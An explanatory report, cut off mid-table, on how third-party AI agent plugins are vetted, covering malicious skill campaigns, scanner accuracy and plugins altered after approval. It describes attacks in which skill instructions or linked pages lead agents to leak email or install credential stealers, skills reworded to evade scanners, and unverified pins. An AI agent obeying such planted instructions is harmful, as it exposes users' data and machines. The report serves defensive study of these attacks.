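# Regulation and Standards for Vetting Third-Party Plugins of AI Agents

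## Agent plugins and the ways software components are vetted

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. Companies and individuals extend agents with plugins, which are components that give the agent new instructions, new tools or both. Outsiders usually write them. A plugin acts with the access its user has given the agent, so a bad one can reach any mailbox, files or passwords that the agent can. Vetting means checking a plugin before or during use, whoever does the checking. Lawmakers, government buyers and standards bodies have spent years writing rules for ordinary software components. How far those rules fit plugins, and who should apply them, is still unsettled.

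Plugins mostly take two forms, and many bundle both. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads and follows. An MCP server is a program, run locally or remotely, that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and outside services. The AI company Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and the skill format in October 2025. By the end of 2025 the protocol had more than 10,000 active public servers, according to *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, by two corporate security practitioners (Badlani and Bansal, 2026).

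### One installation, step by step

Suppose a user wants an agent to arrange meetings and finds a calendar plugin on a marketplace (a site or registry where people find and install plugins). The plugin consists of a skill and an MCP server that the author runs on a remote machine.

Installing a skill copies its folder to the user's computer. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a header giving a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The instructions that follow are in ordinary prose, and the format does not restrict them. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. A validator checks only that the header is valid and follows the naming rules.

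When an agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill. If the user asks to schedule an hour with a colleague next week, the model matches the request to the calendar skill's description and loads the skill's full instructions into its context, the text it works from. The model then takes guidance from both the skill author's instructions and the user's request. If the instructions point to a script, the agent can run it without reading it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a Python script that extracts the fields of a PDF form without loading either the script or the PDF into the model's context.

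With the MCP server, the agent instead connects to the server's address and receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies the types of input and output. The model reads these descriptions too. When the model calls the tool for creating an event, the remote server adds the event to the calendar, using the permission the user granted at setup. A local server would instead run on the user's machine, normally with the same access as the user's account.

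The schema omits the information that matters most for security, namely what else the server can do. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that a server offering to search files may also run arbitrary commands, and that the protocol has no mechanism to detect or prevent this. Skills can be equally unrestricted. In February 2026, skills on OpenClaw, which Bhardwaj describes as the largest open-source agent framework, ran with the agent's full system privileges. Authors could publish them without review, a signature or any declaration of what a skill needed to access.

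Five parties have a hand in such an installation:

- The author writes the plugin and, here, keeps running part of it.
- The marketplace lists it and may check it.
- The agent maker decides how the agent loads plugins, when it asks for permission and, often, which model reads the text.
- The deploying organisation, typically an employer, decides which plugins staff may add and owns much of the data at risk.
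- The user installs the plugin and grants the access.

One body can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for instance, makes agents and also runs a repository of skills.

### What each kind of check proves

Ordinary software also includes third-party code that runs with someone else's access. The industry has developed a range of checks for such code, each narrow in scope.

Publisher identity checks link a component to an account, and a second login factor makes that account harder to steal. At best, these measures establish who published a component, not whether the publisher is competent or well-intentioned. The link to the account can also be weak. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) covers a debate among developers in which one participant described buying the expired email domain of a package's sole author for eight dollars.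 A password reset would then have let him ship code to roughly 70,000 companies.

A code signature lets anyone with the signer's public key confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. The signer may still have signed malware, knowingly or not. Developers in the same debate disagreed about how much signing by authors would add. Supporters pointed to Linux distributions, which have used it since the 1990s. An opponent attributed Linux users' safety to the small number of people who can publish and the delay before release, rather than to signing, because a compromised build system will sign compromised packages too.

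Provenance is a verifiable record of who built a component, from what source and how. The main industry yardstick is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. The levels in SLSA's *Build* track run from 0 to 3:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Catches mistakes; trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
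| 3 | The platform also isolates build runs from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

According to the SLSA specification, a SLSA level does not indicate the quality of a package's code, offers little protection against a producer who deliberately makes malicious software, and does not cover the package's dependencies.

An attack in May 2026 exposed a further limit of provenance. Attackers got into the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, according to Badlani and Bansal. SLSA's own post-mortem (2026) found that code from a poisoned build cache read a login token from the build machine's memory, and the attackers used the token to publish. Every package therefore carried valid provenance naming the correct repository and workflow, and a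 user who checked the record would have found nothing wrong with it. Badlani and Bansal describe this as Level 3 provenance. That label is hard to reconcile with the text of Level 3, because the poisoned cache let one build run influence another and the stolen token let the attackers obtain signatures.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. SLSA's specification compares it to the ingredient label on food. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, an organisation with SBOMs can look up which of its products contain that library. An SBOM does not show that the components are safe, and readers need other evidence to confirm that it is accurate.

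Scanners compare a component with known malicious patterns or have a language model judge it. They use few enough resources to run on every component. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that operates the npm package registry, scans every version published there. In an April 2026 statement quoted by OpenSourceMalware, a GitHub engineer said that hundreds of newly published packages a day contain malicious code and that a person reviews what the scanner flags. A confirmed hit is strong evidence that a component is malicious, but a clean result is only weak evidence of safety. Cisco acknowledges in the documentation for its skill scanner, as quoted by Bhardwaj, that "no findings does not mean no risk".

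Bhardwaj's own tool, SkillFortify, analyses a skill without running it and is meant to prove that the skill cannot access anything it hasn't declared. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms, but its reported score implies that it missed about 20 of the malicious ones. The proof holds only if skills behave as the tool's model assumes.

Human reviewers can catch problems that pattern matching misses, especially changes that make no sense for the product. SLSA's specification cites the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap, where a contractor with access to the code slipped in a change that redirected funds to their own account. A second reviewer could have caught it. But approval covers only the version the reviewer read, and its reliability depends on how carefully they read it. Each review also takes skilled people's time.

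An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it followed stated security practices. (Engineers also use the word for machine-signed records such as provenance.) A buyer can hold the signer accountable for the statement, but still has to trust the signer that it is true. In certification, an independent body confirms that a product or organisation meets a standard. SLSA's specification mentions that customers of commercial software may require certification by a trusted outside auditor. A certificate covers what the auditor examined at the time, and the next release may differ.

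### How long npm took

npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages, shows how slowly such checks arrive. It matters for plugins directly as well, because many local MCP servers are npm packages. The registry dates from 2010 and, by Badlani and Bansal's chronology, first offered two-factor login in 2017. Few people took up the offer. In 2022 only 6.44% of npm users had switched on a second factor, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub starts 2FA transition for all contributors*.

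GitHub then made two-factor authentication (2FA) compulsory for npm maintainers in steps. *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) applied the rule to maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents from 1 February 2022. *Top-500 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) extended it to the top 500 on 31 May. *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) extended it again on 1 November, to every package with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents. The registry was by then twelve years old, and the rule still did not cover the many packages below those thresholds.

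GitHub (2023) next made provenance generally available on 26 September 2023, for public packages built from public source code on supported build services. Trusted publishing lets the build service prove its identity to the registry with a short-lived token, so a project no longer has to store a long-lived password that could be stolen. PyPI, the Python registry, pioneered it in April 2023, but GitHub (2025) did not bring it to npm until 31 July 2025.

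GitHub had meant to let adoption "grow organically", as it admitted in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Six weeks after the launch, on 14 September 2025, it learned of Shai-Hulud, a self-replicating worm that spread through hijacked maintainer accounts and hid in scripts that run when a developer installs a package. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and began to tighten the rules much faster:

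- On 9 December 2025 it revoked npm's old long-lived tokens and made two-factor login the default for new packages, while existing packages kept their settings, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).
- In May 2026 it introduced staged publishing, in which a maintainer approves each release with a second factor before anyone can install it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining this with trusted publishing.
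- In July 2026 a new version of the npm program stopped running install scripts unless the developer allows them, a change set out in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

Some automation tokens can still publish without a second factor. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) gives a target of January 2027 for ending this. Staged and trusted publishing, which InfoQ considers the strongest protections, are still optional.

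The security firm Bloom Security found a flaw in trusted publishing as well. Until a project's first successful release, npm identified its source repository by name and ignored its permanent ID number, so anyone who claimed an abandoned name could gain the right to publish. The flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). GitHub received the report in June 2026 and in October began cancelling unused configurations after 48 hours.

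Badlani and Bansal argue that agent plugins have started over with none of these controls. They cite a test in which the firm OX Security submitted a malicious entry to eleven MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. "None" is an overstatement, because an MCP server published on npm passes through npm's scanner like any other package, and Bhardwaj notes that Anthropic moderates its own skill repository. But npm's history supports their broader point. Its optional two-factor login went almost unused for five years, and its fastest series of changes came only after a worm.

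### Where plugins differ from packages

Copying npm's controls across would still leave three problems, and the calendar plugin can illustrate all of them.

A skill can do harm through instructions written in plain English. For example, it could tell the agent to paste the user's recent correspondence with each guest into the event notes, so that everyone has the background. This reads like helpful advice, but because the agent has access to the mailbox, the next invitation would send private email to outsiders. The skill's folder would contain no malicious code, and checks of its signature, provenance and SBOM would find nothing wrong. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may direct its model Claude to leak data, and it advises users to read through any skill from a less trusted source before using it.

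Reading the instructions does help, since anyone can understand them, while most people can't read code. But the reviewer has to judge purpose as well as content, because a sales team might want exactly that instruction. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats hostile instructions inside skills as a security risk in their own right, alongside the mass upload of malicious skills to OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, in early 2026. Plain-language instructions also do not fit well within legal definitions of software.

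The effect of an instruction also depends on the model that reads it. A script does the same thing each time it receives the same input, and Anthropic recommends scripts for some tasks for that reason. A model given the same written instructions may act differently each time. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes fixed workflows and tools with a schema as verifiable before use, and skills as only partly verifiable. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of plugin and model tested. One model may refuse to paste private email into an invitation where another complies. An agent maker who switches models can change what every installed skill does without anyone editing a plugin file. The usual defence against unwanted change is pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact, reviewed version, but pinning a plugin does not prevent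 the model from changing.

Pinning also does not prevent changes to a plugin's remote parts. When the author edits the calendar server, every user gets the new behaviour at the next call, without installing anything. Ordinary web services also change without notice, but they do not usually send new instructions to a program that can open the user's mailbox. A skill can create the same risk by sending the agent to a web page. Badlani and Bansal describe a June 2026 test in which a security firm got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and reportedly reached about 26,000 agents. The skill fetched its payload from an outside link that the scanners never rechecked.

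Some tools address part of this problem. MCPShield, which Bhardwaj reviews, detects later edits to each MCP server's configuration by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint would stay the same if the server's program changed but its configuration did not.

### Five questions for every case

Marketplaces, laws, purchasing rules and certificates approach these problems from different directions. Five questions make them comparable.

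1. Who checks? Any of the five parties could, or an outside body. Their incentives differ: a marketplace gains from a large catalogue, while an employer bears the loss if its data leaks.
2. What do they check? It may be the publisher's account, the files, the live remote server, the plugin's behaviour with a particular model, or the supplier's paperwork.
3. Who pays? Automated scanning costs little per plugin. Expert review costs a great deal more, and a fee that a software company would barely notice could drive out a hobbyist who gives a plugin away.
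4. How often do they check, and what happens when the plugin changes? npm scans each new version, but a remote server can change without a version that anyone could submit for scanning.
5. Who answers for a failure? Two-factor login, provenance and trusted publishing can all help to trace where a malicious release came from. None of them settles who compensates the user whose email has leaked, which is a matter for law or contract.

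## Malicious skills on ClawHub and what scanning finds

People host OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, on their own computers and often connect it to their email, messages and calendar. In January 2026 anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish OpenClaw skills on ClawHub, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Late that month attackers signed up as developers and began uploading malicious skills.

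### The ClawHavoc campaign

The security firm Koi published the first full count of malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February. Its researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on the site, and checked each finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

The 335 skills worked in nearly the same way. Each had professional-looking documentation with a prerequisites section that told the user to install something else first. On Windows this was a program that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac it was a script to paste into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals sell on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords, browser data, login keys for remote machines, Telegram sessions, documents and the contents of more than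 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The skill folder did not need to contain any malware, because its text and a link led the user to install it.

More than 100 of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's own, to catch users who mistyped it. Seventeen offered to connect the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services, like the calendar plugin in the earlier example.

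The six skills outside the main campaign varied more. Two were working search tools for a prediction market, but one line among hundreds gave the attacker control of the machine during an ordinary search. Three relied on a fake authentication tool. The last was presented as a weather tool, but it read the file where the agent stores its credentials and sent the contents to an outside address.

By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. According to VPNCentral, the security company Antiy had meanwhile traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677 of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says the campaign "compromised" at least 1,184 skills, which suggests that attackers tampered with other people's work, but VPNCentral reports that they uploaded their own. The difference matters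 for prevention because two-factor login doesn't stop an attacker who opens a new account. A cap on uploads from new accounts would have slowed this campaign considerably.

### What ClawHub changed

In the same month, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, announced a partnership with VirusTotal, as The Hacker News reported. VirusTotal, which checks files with around seventy antivirus engines, had just reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills in *From Automation to Infection* (2026).

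Under the new procedure OpenClaw described, ClawHub packs each published skill into an archive and computes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. If VirusTotal has already analysed an archive with that fingerprint, ClawHub reuses the result. Otherwise it uploads the archive to VirusTotal, and a language model reads the whole package and summarises what it does, including whether its instructions could push an agent into unsafe behaviour. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model judges benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

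OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and acknowledged that a harmful instruction in natural language will not trigger a virus signature. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that by April ClawHub also searched code for known dangerous patterns, searched instructions for signs of prompt injection (text meant to hijack the model), and had a language model assess each skill's description and permissions. Tencent judged this scanning effective against crude attacks like ClawHavoc, where the malicious command appears openly in the document. By the end of May, ClawHub had added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and used a language model to combine all the evidence into one verdict. It had proposed signatures for skills but had not introduced them.

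ClawHub checked almost nothing in January but now uses outside tools to check every skill. OpenClaw's announcement mentions no fee for authors. Daily scans help when VirusTotal learns of a threat late, but skills altered after approval raise separate problems. Users are still largely responsible for failures, and OpenClaw tells them to review a skill's permissions and not to treat a clean scan as proof of safety.

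Malicious skills have continued to appear. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported two more password stealers for the Mac. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report by the security company Acronis. *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes a malicious skill on another marketplace, skills.sh. The skill was still there in late November, marked as having passed three independent security audits.

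### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Published estimates of how many skills are bad range from 0.3% to nearly half. Much of the difference comes from whether "bad" means malicious or vulnerable. A malicious skill is one whose author intends harm. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, or handles data carelessly, whatever its author intended. For example, a skill that writes a password into a log file is vulnerable even if its author did not know better.

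The most cited figure, 26.1%, is the share of skills found to be vulnerable in a January 2026 study by Liu and colleagues. The study looked for 14 patterns in four categories: prompt injection, data exfiltration, privilege escalation and supply-chain risks. Li and colleagues give the study's size as 42,447 skills, but *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 31,132. The larger number is probably how many skills were collected and the smaller how many were analysed. If so, about 8,100 skills were vulnerable, rather than 11,100.

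The security firm Snyk also looked mainly for flaws. Its audit of 3,984 skills found 283 that exposed sensitive credentials, according to TechInformed. In a second write-up, Snyk reported a larger set of skills with security issues, and its human reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in some of them. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) cites a different Snyk result, that 13.4% of audited skills from ClawHub and skills.sh had critical issues.

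Other counts were meant to measure malicious skills, but they drew on different sets of skills. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports figures from the security company ESET for the first half of the year. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), from VirusTotal, covers skills that reached VirusTotal's own service.

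| Source | Skills examined | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 malicious | About 7.7% |
| Antiy, via VPNCentral | No total given | 1,184 malicious | Unknown |
| Snyk, via TechInformed | 3,984 | 283 exposing credentials | 7.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, via Li and colleagues | 42,447 (or 31,132) | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
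| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 malicious | 0.3% |
| ESET, via Expert Insights | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 malicious | 0.3% |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 submitted to it | 6,637 malicious | 18.5% |

VirusTotal's share is high partly because people tend to submit files they have doubts about, so its collection is not a representative sample of any marketplace. Koc and colleagues' snapshot has the opposite bias because it covers only the skills still public on ClawHub after four months of removals. Their "malicious" verdicts also include some skills that are no danger to the person installing them. One openly helped agents get past websites' defences against bots, and ClawHub refused it much as it might refuse a hacking tool.

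Counts of malicious skills in the same marketplace can differ even when they cover the same weeks. Bitdefender, a security company, found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. Koi's figure was 12%. Antiy's total of 1,184 by 5 February is higher than Koi's 824 eleven days later, possibly because Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already removed.

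Secondary reports have blurred these distinctions further. Gadget Review's *Hackers Poison Popular AI Assistant With 341 Malicious Skills* turned Koi's result into "one in eight downloads". Koi counted listings, and the malicious ones could account for a much larger or smaller share of downloads. A few skills can reach many people. Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign that accumulated more than 1.7 million installations. Saha and colleagues write that up to 47% of ClawHub skills show "malicious behavior or security issues", but this figure includes skills that are only insecure, so the malicious share could be much lower. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* describes "hundreds" of skills with malicious characteristics among 3,016 that VirusTotal had analysed, but those characteristics range from insecure coding to clear malice.

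*A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) distinguishes vulnerable skills from likely malicious ones but seems to credit the wrong source. It attributes to NVIDIA the finding that a quarter of skills were vulnerable and one in twenty showed likely malicious intent. That finding probably comes from Liu and colleagues' study, whose method NVIDIA's scanner builds on. If so, their detector flagged about five skills as vulnerable for each one it flagged as likely malicious.

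### How scanners reach a verdict

Signature scanning compares files with a database of known malware or searches text for known dangerous patterns. It is fast and gives the same answer every time. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as almost free of false alarms for known artefacts with clear signatures. It does much worse with anything new. In October 2026 VirusTotal described a Mac password stealer that only 6 of 76 antivirus engines recognised at the time. ClawHavoc spread the same kind of malware.

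Data-flow analysis traces where a program gets its data and where the data ends up. In the fake weather skill, it would connect the credentials file to the outside address, even if no one had seen that skill before. But many legitimate skills also send data out. For example, a calendar plugin has to send appointments to a calendar. SkillSpector's data exfiltration warnings were slightly more common among skills that ClawHub judged clean (1,196) than among suspicious ones (996). The analysis can show that data leaves the machine, but someone still has to decide whether the user wanted it sent.

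The third method is to have a language model read the skill and judge whether its behaviour fits its stated purpose. Only this method can deal with harmful instructions in ordinary English, which are common. In VirusTotal's October analysis, 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code. The model's judgement can vary, and Koc and colleagues note that a different model could change which skills are classed as clean or suspicious. An attacker can also put text in a skill that addresses the model directly, so Yang and colleagues built their auditor to treat every skill as untrusted input.

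A reviewer can also run the skill in an isolated environment and watch what it does. Koc and colleagues expect this to give the most accurate signal, but it takes a lot of resources and is hard to do for a whole marketplace. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence against a skill is often spread across its instructions, code and configuration, and that dynamic methods like this one capture only part of it, as do static and language-model methods.

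### Detection, false alarms and disagreement

The largest comparison so far is Koc and colleagues' study of 67,453 skills, which ClawHub had scanned with VirusTotal, SkillSpector, and a static scanner that searches for code and text patterns. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were assessing their own employers' tools, but the results are unflattering, which makes them more credible.

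| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Of clean skills | Of suspicious skills | Of malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static scanner | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

"Clean", "suspicious" and "malicious" here are ClawHub's final verdicts. A language model assigned them after receiving the scanners' output, and the published data contain no human verdicts to check them against. The percentages therefore show how often each scanner agreed with ClawHub, not its true detection rate.

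Even so, the scanners often disagreed. More than half the skills, 35,600, had at least one flag, but all three scanners flagged only 468. Of the flagged skills, 82% had a flag from only one scanner. SkillSpector flagged almost half the catalogue but only 14 of the 206 malicious skills. Koc and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the tools examine. VirusTotal checks bundled files for malware, while SkillSpector checks for instructions that claim too much authority or disclose too little. Fifty of the malicious skills had no flags from any scanner, and the verdict on those was based on provenance, metadata and moderation history.

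Many of SkillSpector's flags point to real risks in skills that do not appear malicious. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received the maximum risk score of 100 because of how much access the user gives it, but ClawHub judged it clean because it openly does what it promises. A skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer for controlling a television device was judged suspicious because it contained poorly disclosed ways for others to send it commands. A marketplace that removed every skill with such a warning would lose a large part of its catalogue.

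In Churchill's small test of one company's 53 skills, SkillSpector flagged 39 and advised against installing 15. Nearly all of those 15 were official plugins from the vendors of tools the company used every day. The six skills the company had written itself passed. Churchill ran only the static part of the scanner, and also using a language model might have removed some of the alarms.

Scanners also detect fewer malicious skills when attackers adapt. Saha and colleagues built a copy of ClawHub's scanning process and tested it on malicious skills reworded to look harmless. Depending on the strategy, 36.5% to 100% avoided a blocking verdict. Some of these might still have carried a warning on the real marketplace, but users could have installed them.

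VirusTotal found, however, that only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills in its data (1.4%) hid the harmful instruction from a person reading the page, a figure it calls a lower bound. In most of the others, a reviewer who opened the raw files could see the harmful text or code, even if its author had made it look routine. This is a reasonable argument for having people review skills, provided there are enough reviewers.

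### What this means for reviewing every plugin

The number of people needed depends on a calculation that accuracy figures tend to obscure. In a hypothetical marketplace of 35,000 plugins, 1% are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These rates are more favorable than some of the results above.

The scanner catches 315 of the 350 malicious plugins. It also flags 5% of the 34,650 harmless ones, which makes about 1,730 false alarms. So although the scanner classifies about 95% of plugins correctly, only 15% of the roughly 2,050 it flags are malicious. Harmless plugins outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

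Changing one number at a time shows which matters most:

| Malicious share | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Malicious plugins missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 35 | About 1,730 | 15% |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | 3 or 4 | About 1,730 | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 35 | About 350 | 48% |
| 0.3% | 90% | 5% | 10 or 11 | About 1,740 | 5% |

Better detection lets fewer malicious plugins through but barely changes the reviewers' workload, which would fall sharply with fewer false alarms. In the last row, the malicious share is close to what Koc and colleagues and ESET found, and 19 out of 20 flags are wrong. As a marketplace gets cleaner, each flag is less likely to be correct, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start approving flagged plugins without checking them carefully.

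This scanner would still help a body that had to review all 35,000 plugins. If each review takes half an hour (also an invented figure), one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read every plugin, but about six months to read only the flagged ones. ClawHub also gained around 550 skills a day between mid-February and the end of May. At the same rates, these would produce some 32 flags a day, enough work for two full-time reviewers, before counting updates to existing skills. Most of the saving would disappear with a scanner like SkillSpector, which flags nearly half of all skills.

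Such a body should therefore use flags to decide which plugins a person reviews next. Blocking every flagged plugin automatically would remove more than five harmless ones for each malicious one, and a hobbyist whose plugin disappeared might not bother to appeal. ClawHub's middle category, a warning without a block, avoids some of that damage but leaves real threats available.

The rule that creates the duty must also specify what reviewers look for. If it covers vulnerabilities as well as malicious behavior, more than 9,000 of the 35,000 plugins would need repair at the 26.1% rate reported by Liu and colleagues. Most of these plugins probably come from developers who meant no harm and need time and advice to fix their work, whereas a plugin that steals passwords must be removed within hours.

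Nobody would read the 35 malicious plugins that the scanner missed, and they would go on sale or into the catalogue with an official approval, like the skill on skills.sh that passed three audits. Users would have more reason to trust them than if no one had checked. A reviewing body would need to publish its measured error rates, state what its approval covers, and be able to withdraw an approval quickly when someone reports a plugin it has passed.

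## Plugins that changed after they were approved

A plugin can also be correctly approved and become harmful later. Researchers reported four such failures between September 2025 and September 2026. The causes were a new version, a rewritten web page, altered files under an old name, and agents that installed something other than the reviewed code.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. An independent engineer in Paris published an MCP server for it on npm as postmark-mcp. Koi says the server used code from Postmark's official repository. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own server on npm.

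Developers approved the package informally. Its creator used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, the first 15 versions worked as promised, and developers recommended the tool to their teams. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the creator's server. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

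Koi's monitoring software flagged the new behaviour. The firm published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Users had therefore been exposed for about eight days before the public warning. On 26 September, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, also listed 1.0.16 as the version that turned malicious.

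Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, admits that its damage estimate is a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, each by a different organisation. If each of those 300 organisations leaked 10 to 50 emails a day, the total would have been 3,000 to 15,000 a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed. If that is right, the weekly rate can't have lasted long, and some of the downloads were probably of harmless versions.

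Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed kept leaking email. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 were unaffected.

### The web page behind AIR's test skill

Pinning would not have helped against a June 2026 test by the security firm AIR, which Badlani and Bansal describe. AIR's skill offered to interview the user briefly about their brand and then design a landing page with Google's design tool Stitch. For setup, it sent the agent to a page that looked like Stitch's documentation but that AIR controlled.

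Hoppe (2026) checked AIR's account against the traces the test had left on GitHub in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. He found no malicious line in the skill's file, and the instructions were what an honest author might write for a new tool. The skill passed every scanner AIR tried, according to The Hacker News (2026). Constantin (2026) points out in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR could rewrite the page at any time after the scan without changing the approved file.

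AIR disclosed the test on 22 June. The figure of 26,000 agents comes only from AIR, which sells tools for vetting plugins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* later said the firm had "seized control" of those agents, but the payload only collected an email address. Hoppe could still read the skill's file online on 23 September.

### Cloned skills on skills.sh

The campaign that Li and colleagues mention, with 1.7 million installations, began on 2 July 2026. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker copied the GitHub project of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a nearly identical name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, owned by the cloud company Vercel. They were still exact copies of the originals, so a reviewer would have been right to approve them.

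On 11 July the attacker added a setup document that led agents to download and run a program that steals credentials. The skills kept their names, listings and existing installations, and that day they reached eighth place on the marketplace's trending list. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, so a reviewer who reread only those files would have missed the change.

Zenity, which sells security software for agents, found the malicious skills on 1 August while running a large batch of skills to observe their behaviour. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, but the skills had been available for three weeks. The same attacker uploaded two packages to PyPI in July, and outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair to skills.sh because the PyPI packages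 contained the stealing program itself, which is easier to recognise than a written instruction to fetch one.

The 1.7 million figure adds up the marketplace's installation counts for several related skills, including some installations from before 11 July, so it is not a count of victims. Zenity says it does not know how many people the total represents. Individual skills showed close to 300,000 installations each. If most users installed all the related skills together, the number of separate installations may be nearer to 300,000.

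As with postmark-mcp, removing the skills from the marketplace did not delete them from users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that users had to delete them by hand. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had apparently reserved for later attacks.

### Plugin4Shell and the unverified pin

When a marketplace pins a plugin, it records the 40-character identifier of the code snapshot it reviewed, and agents are supposed to install only that snapshot. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent describes pinned installations as unaffected by later changes in the repository, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

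On 17 September 2026 AIR reported that four major coding agents requested the pinned snapshot of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository, whether the author, a new owner or someone who had stolen the author's login, could therefore make the agent install other code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace a plugin already in use without the user doing anything.

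The repair is short. After installing, the agent compares what is on the disk with the pin and stops if they differ, as Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains. AIR had told all four makers in June, and their responses varied:

| Agent | Maker | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
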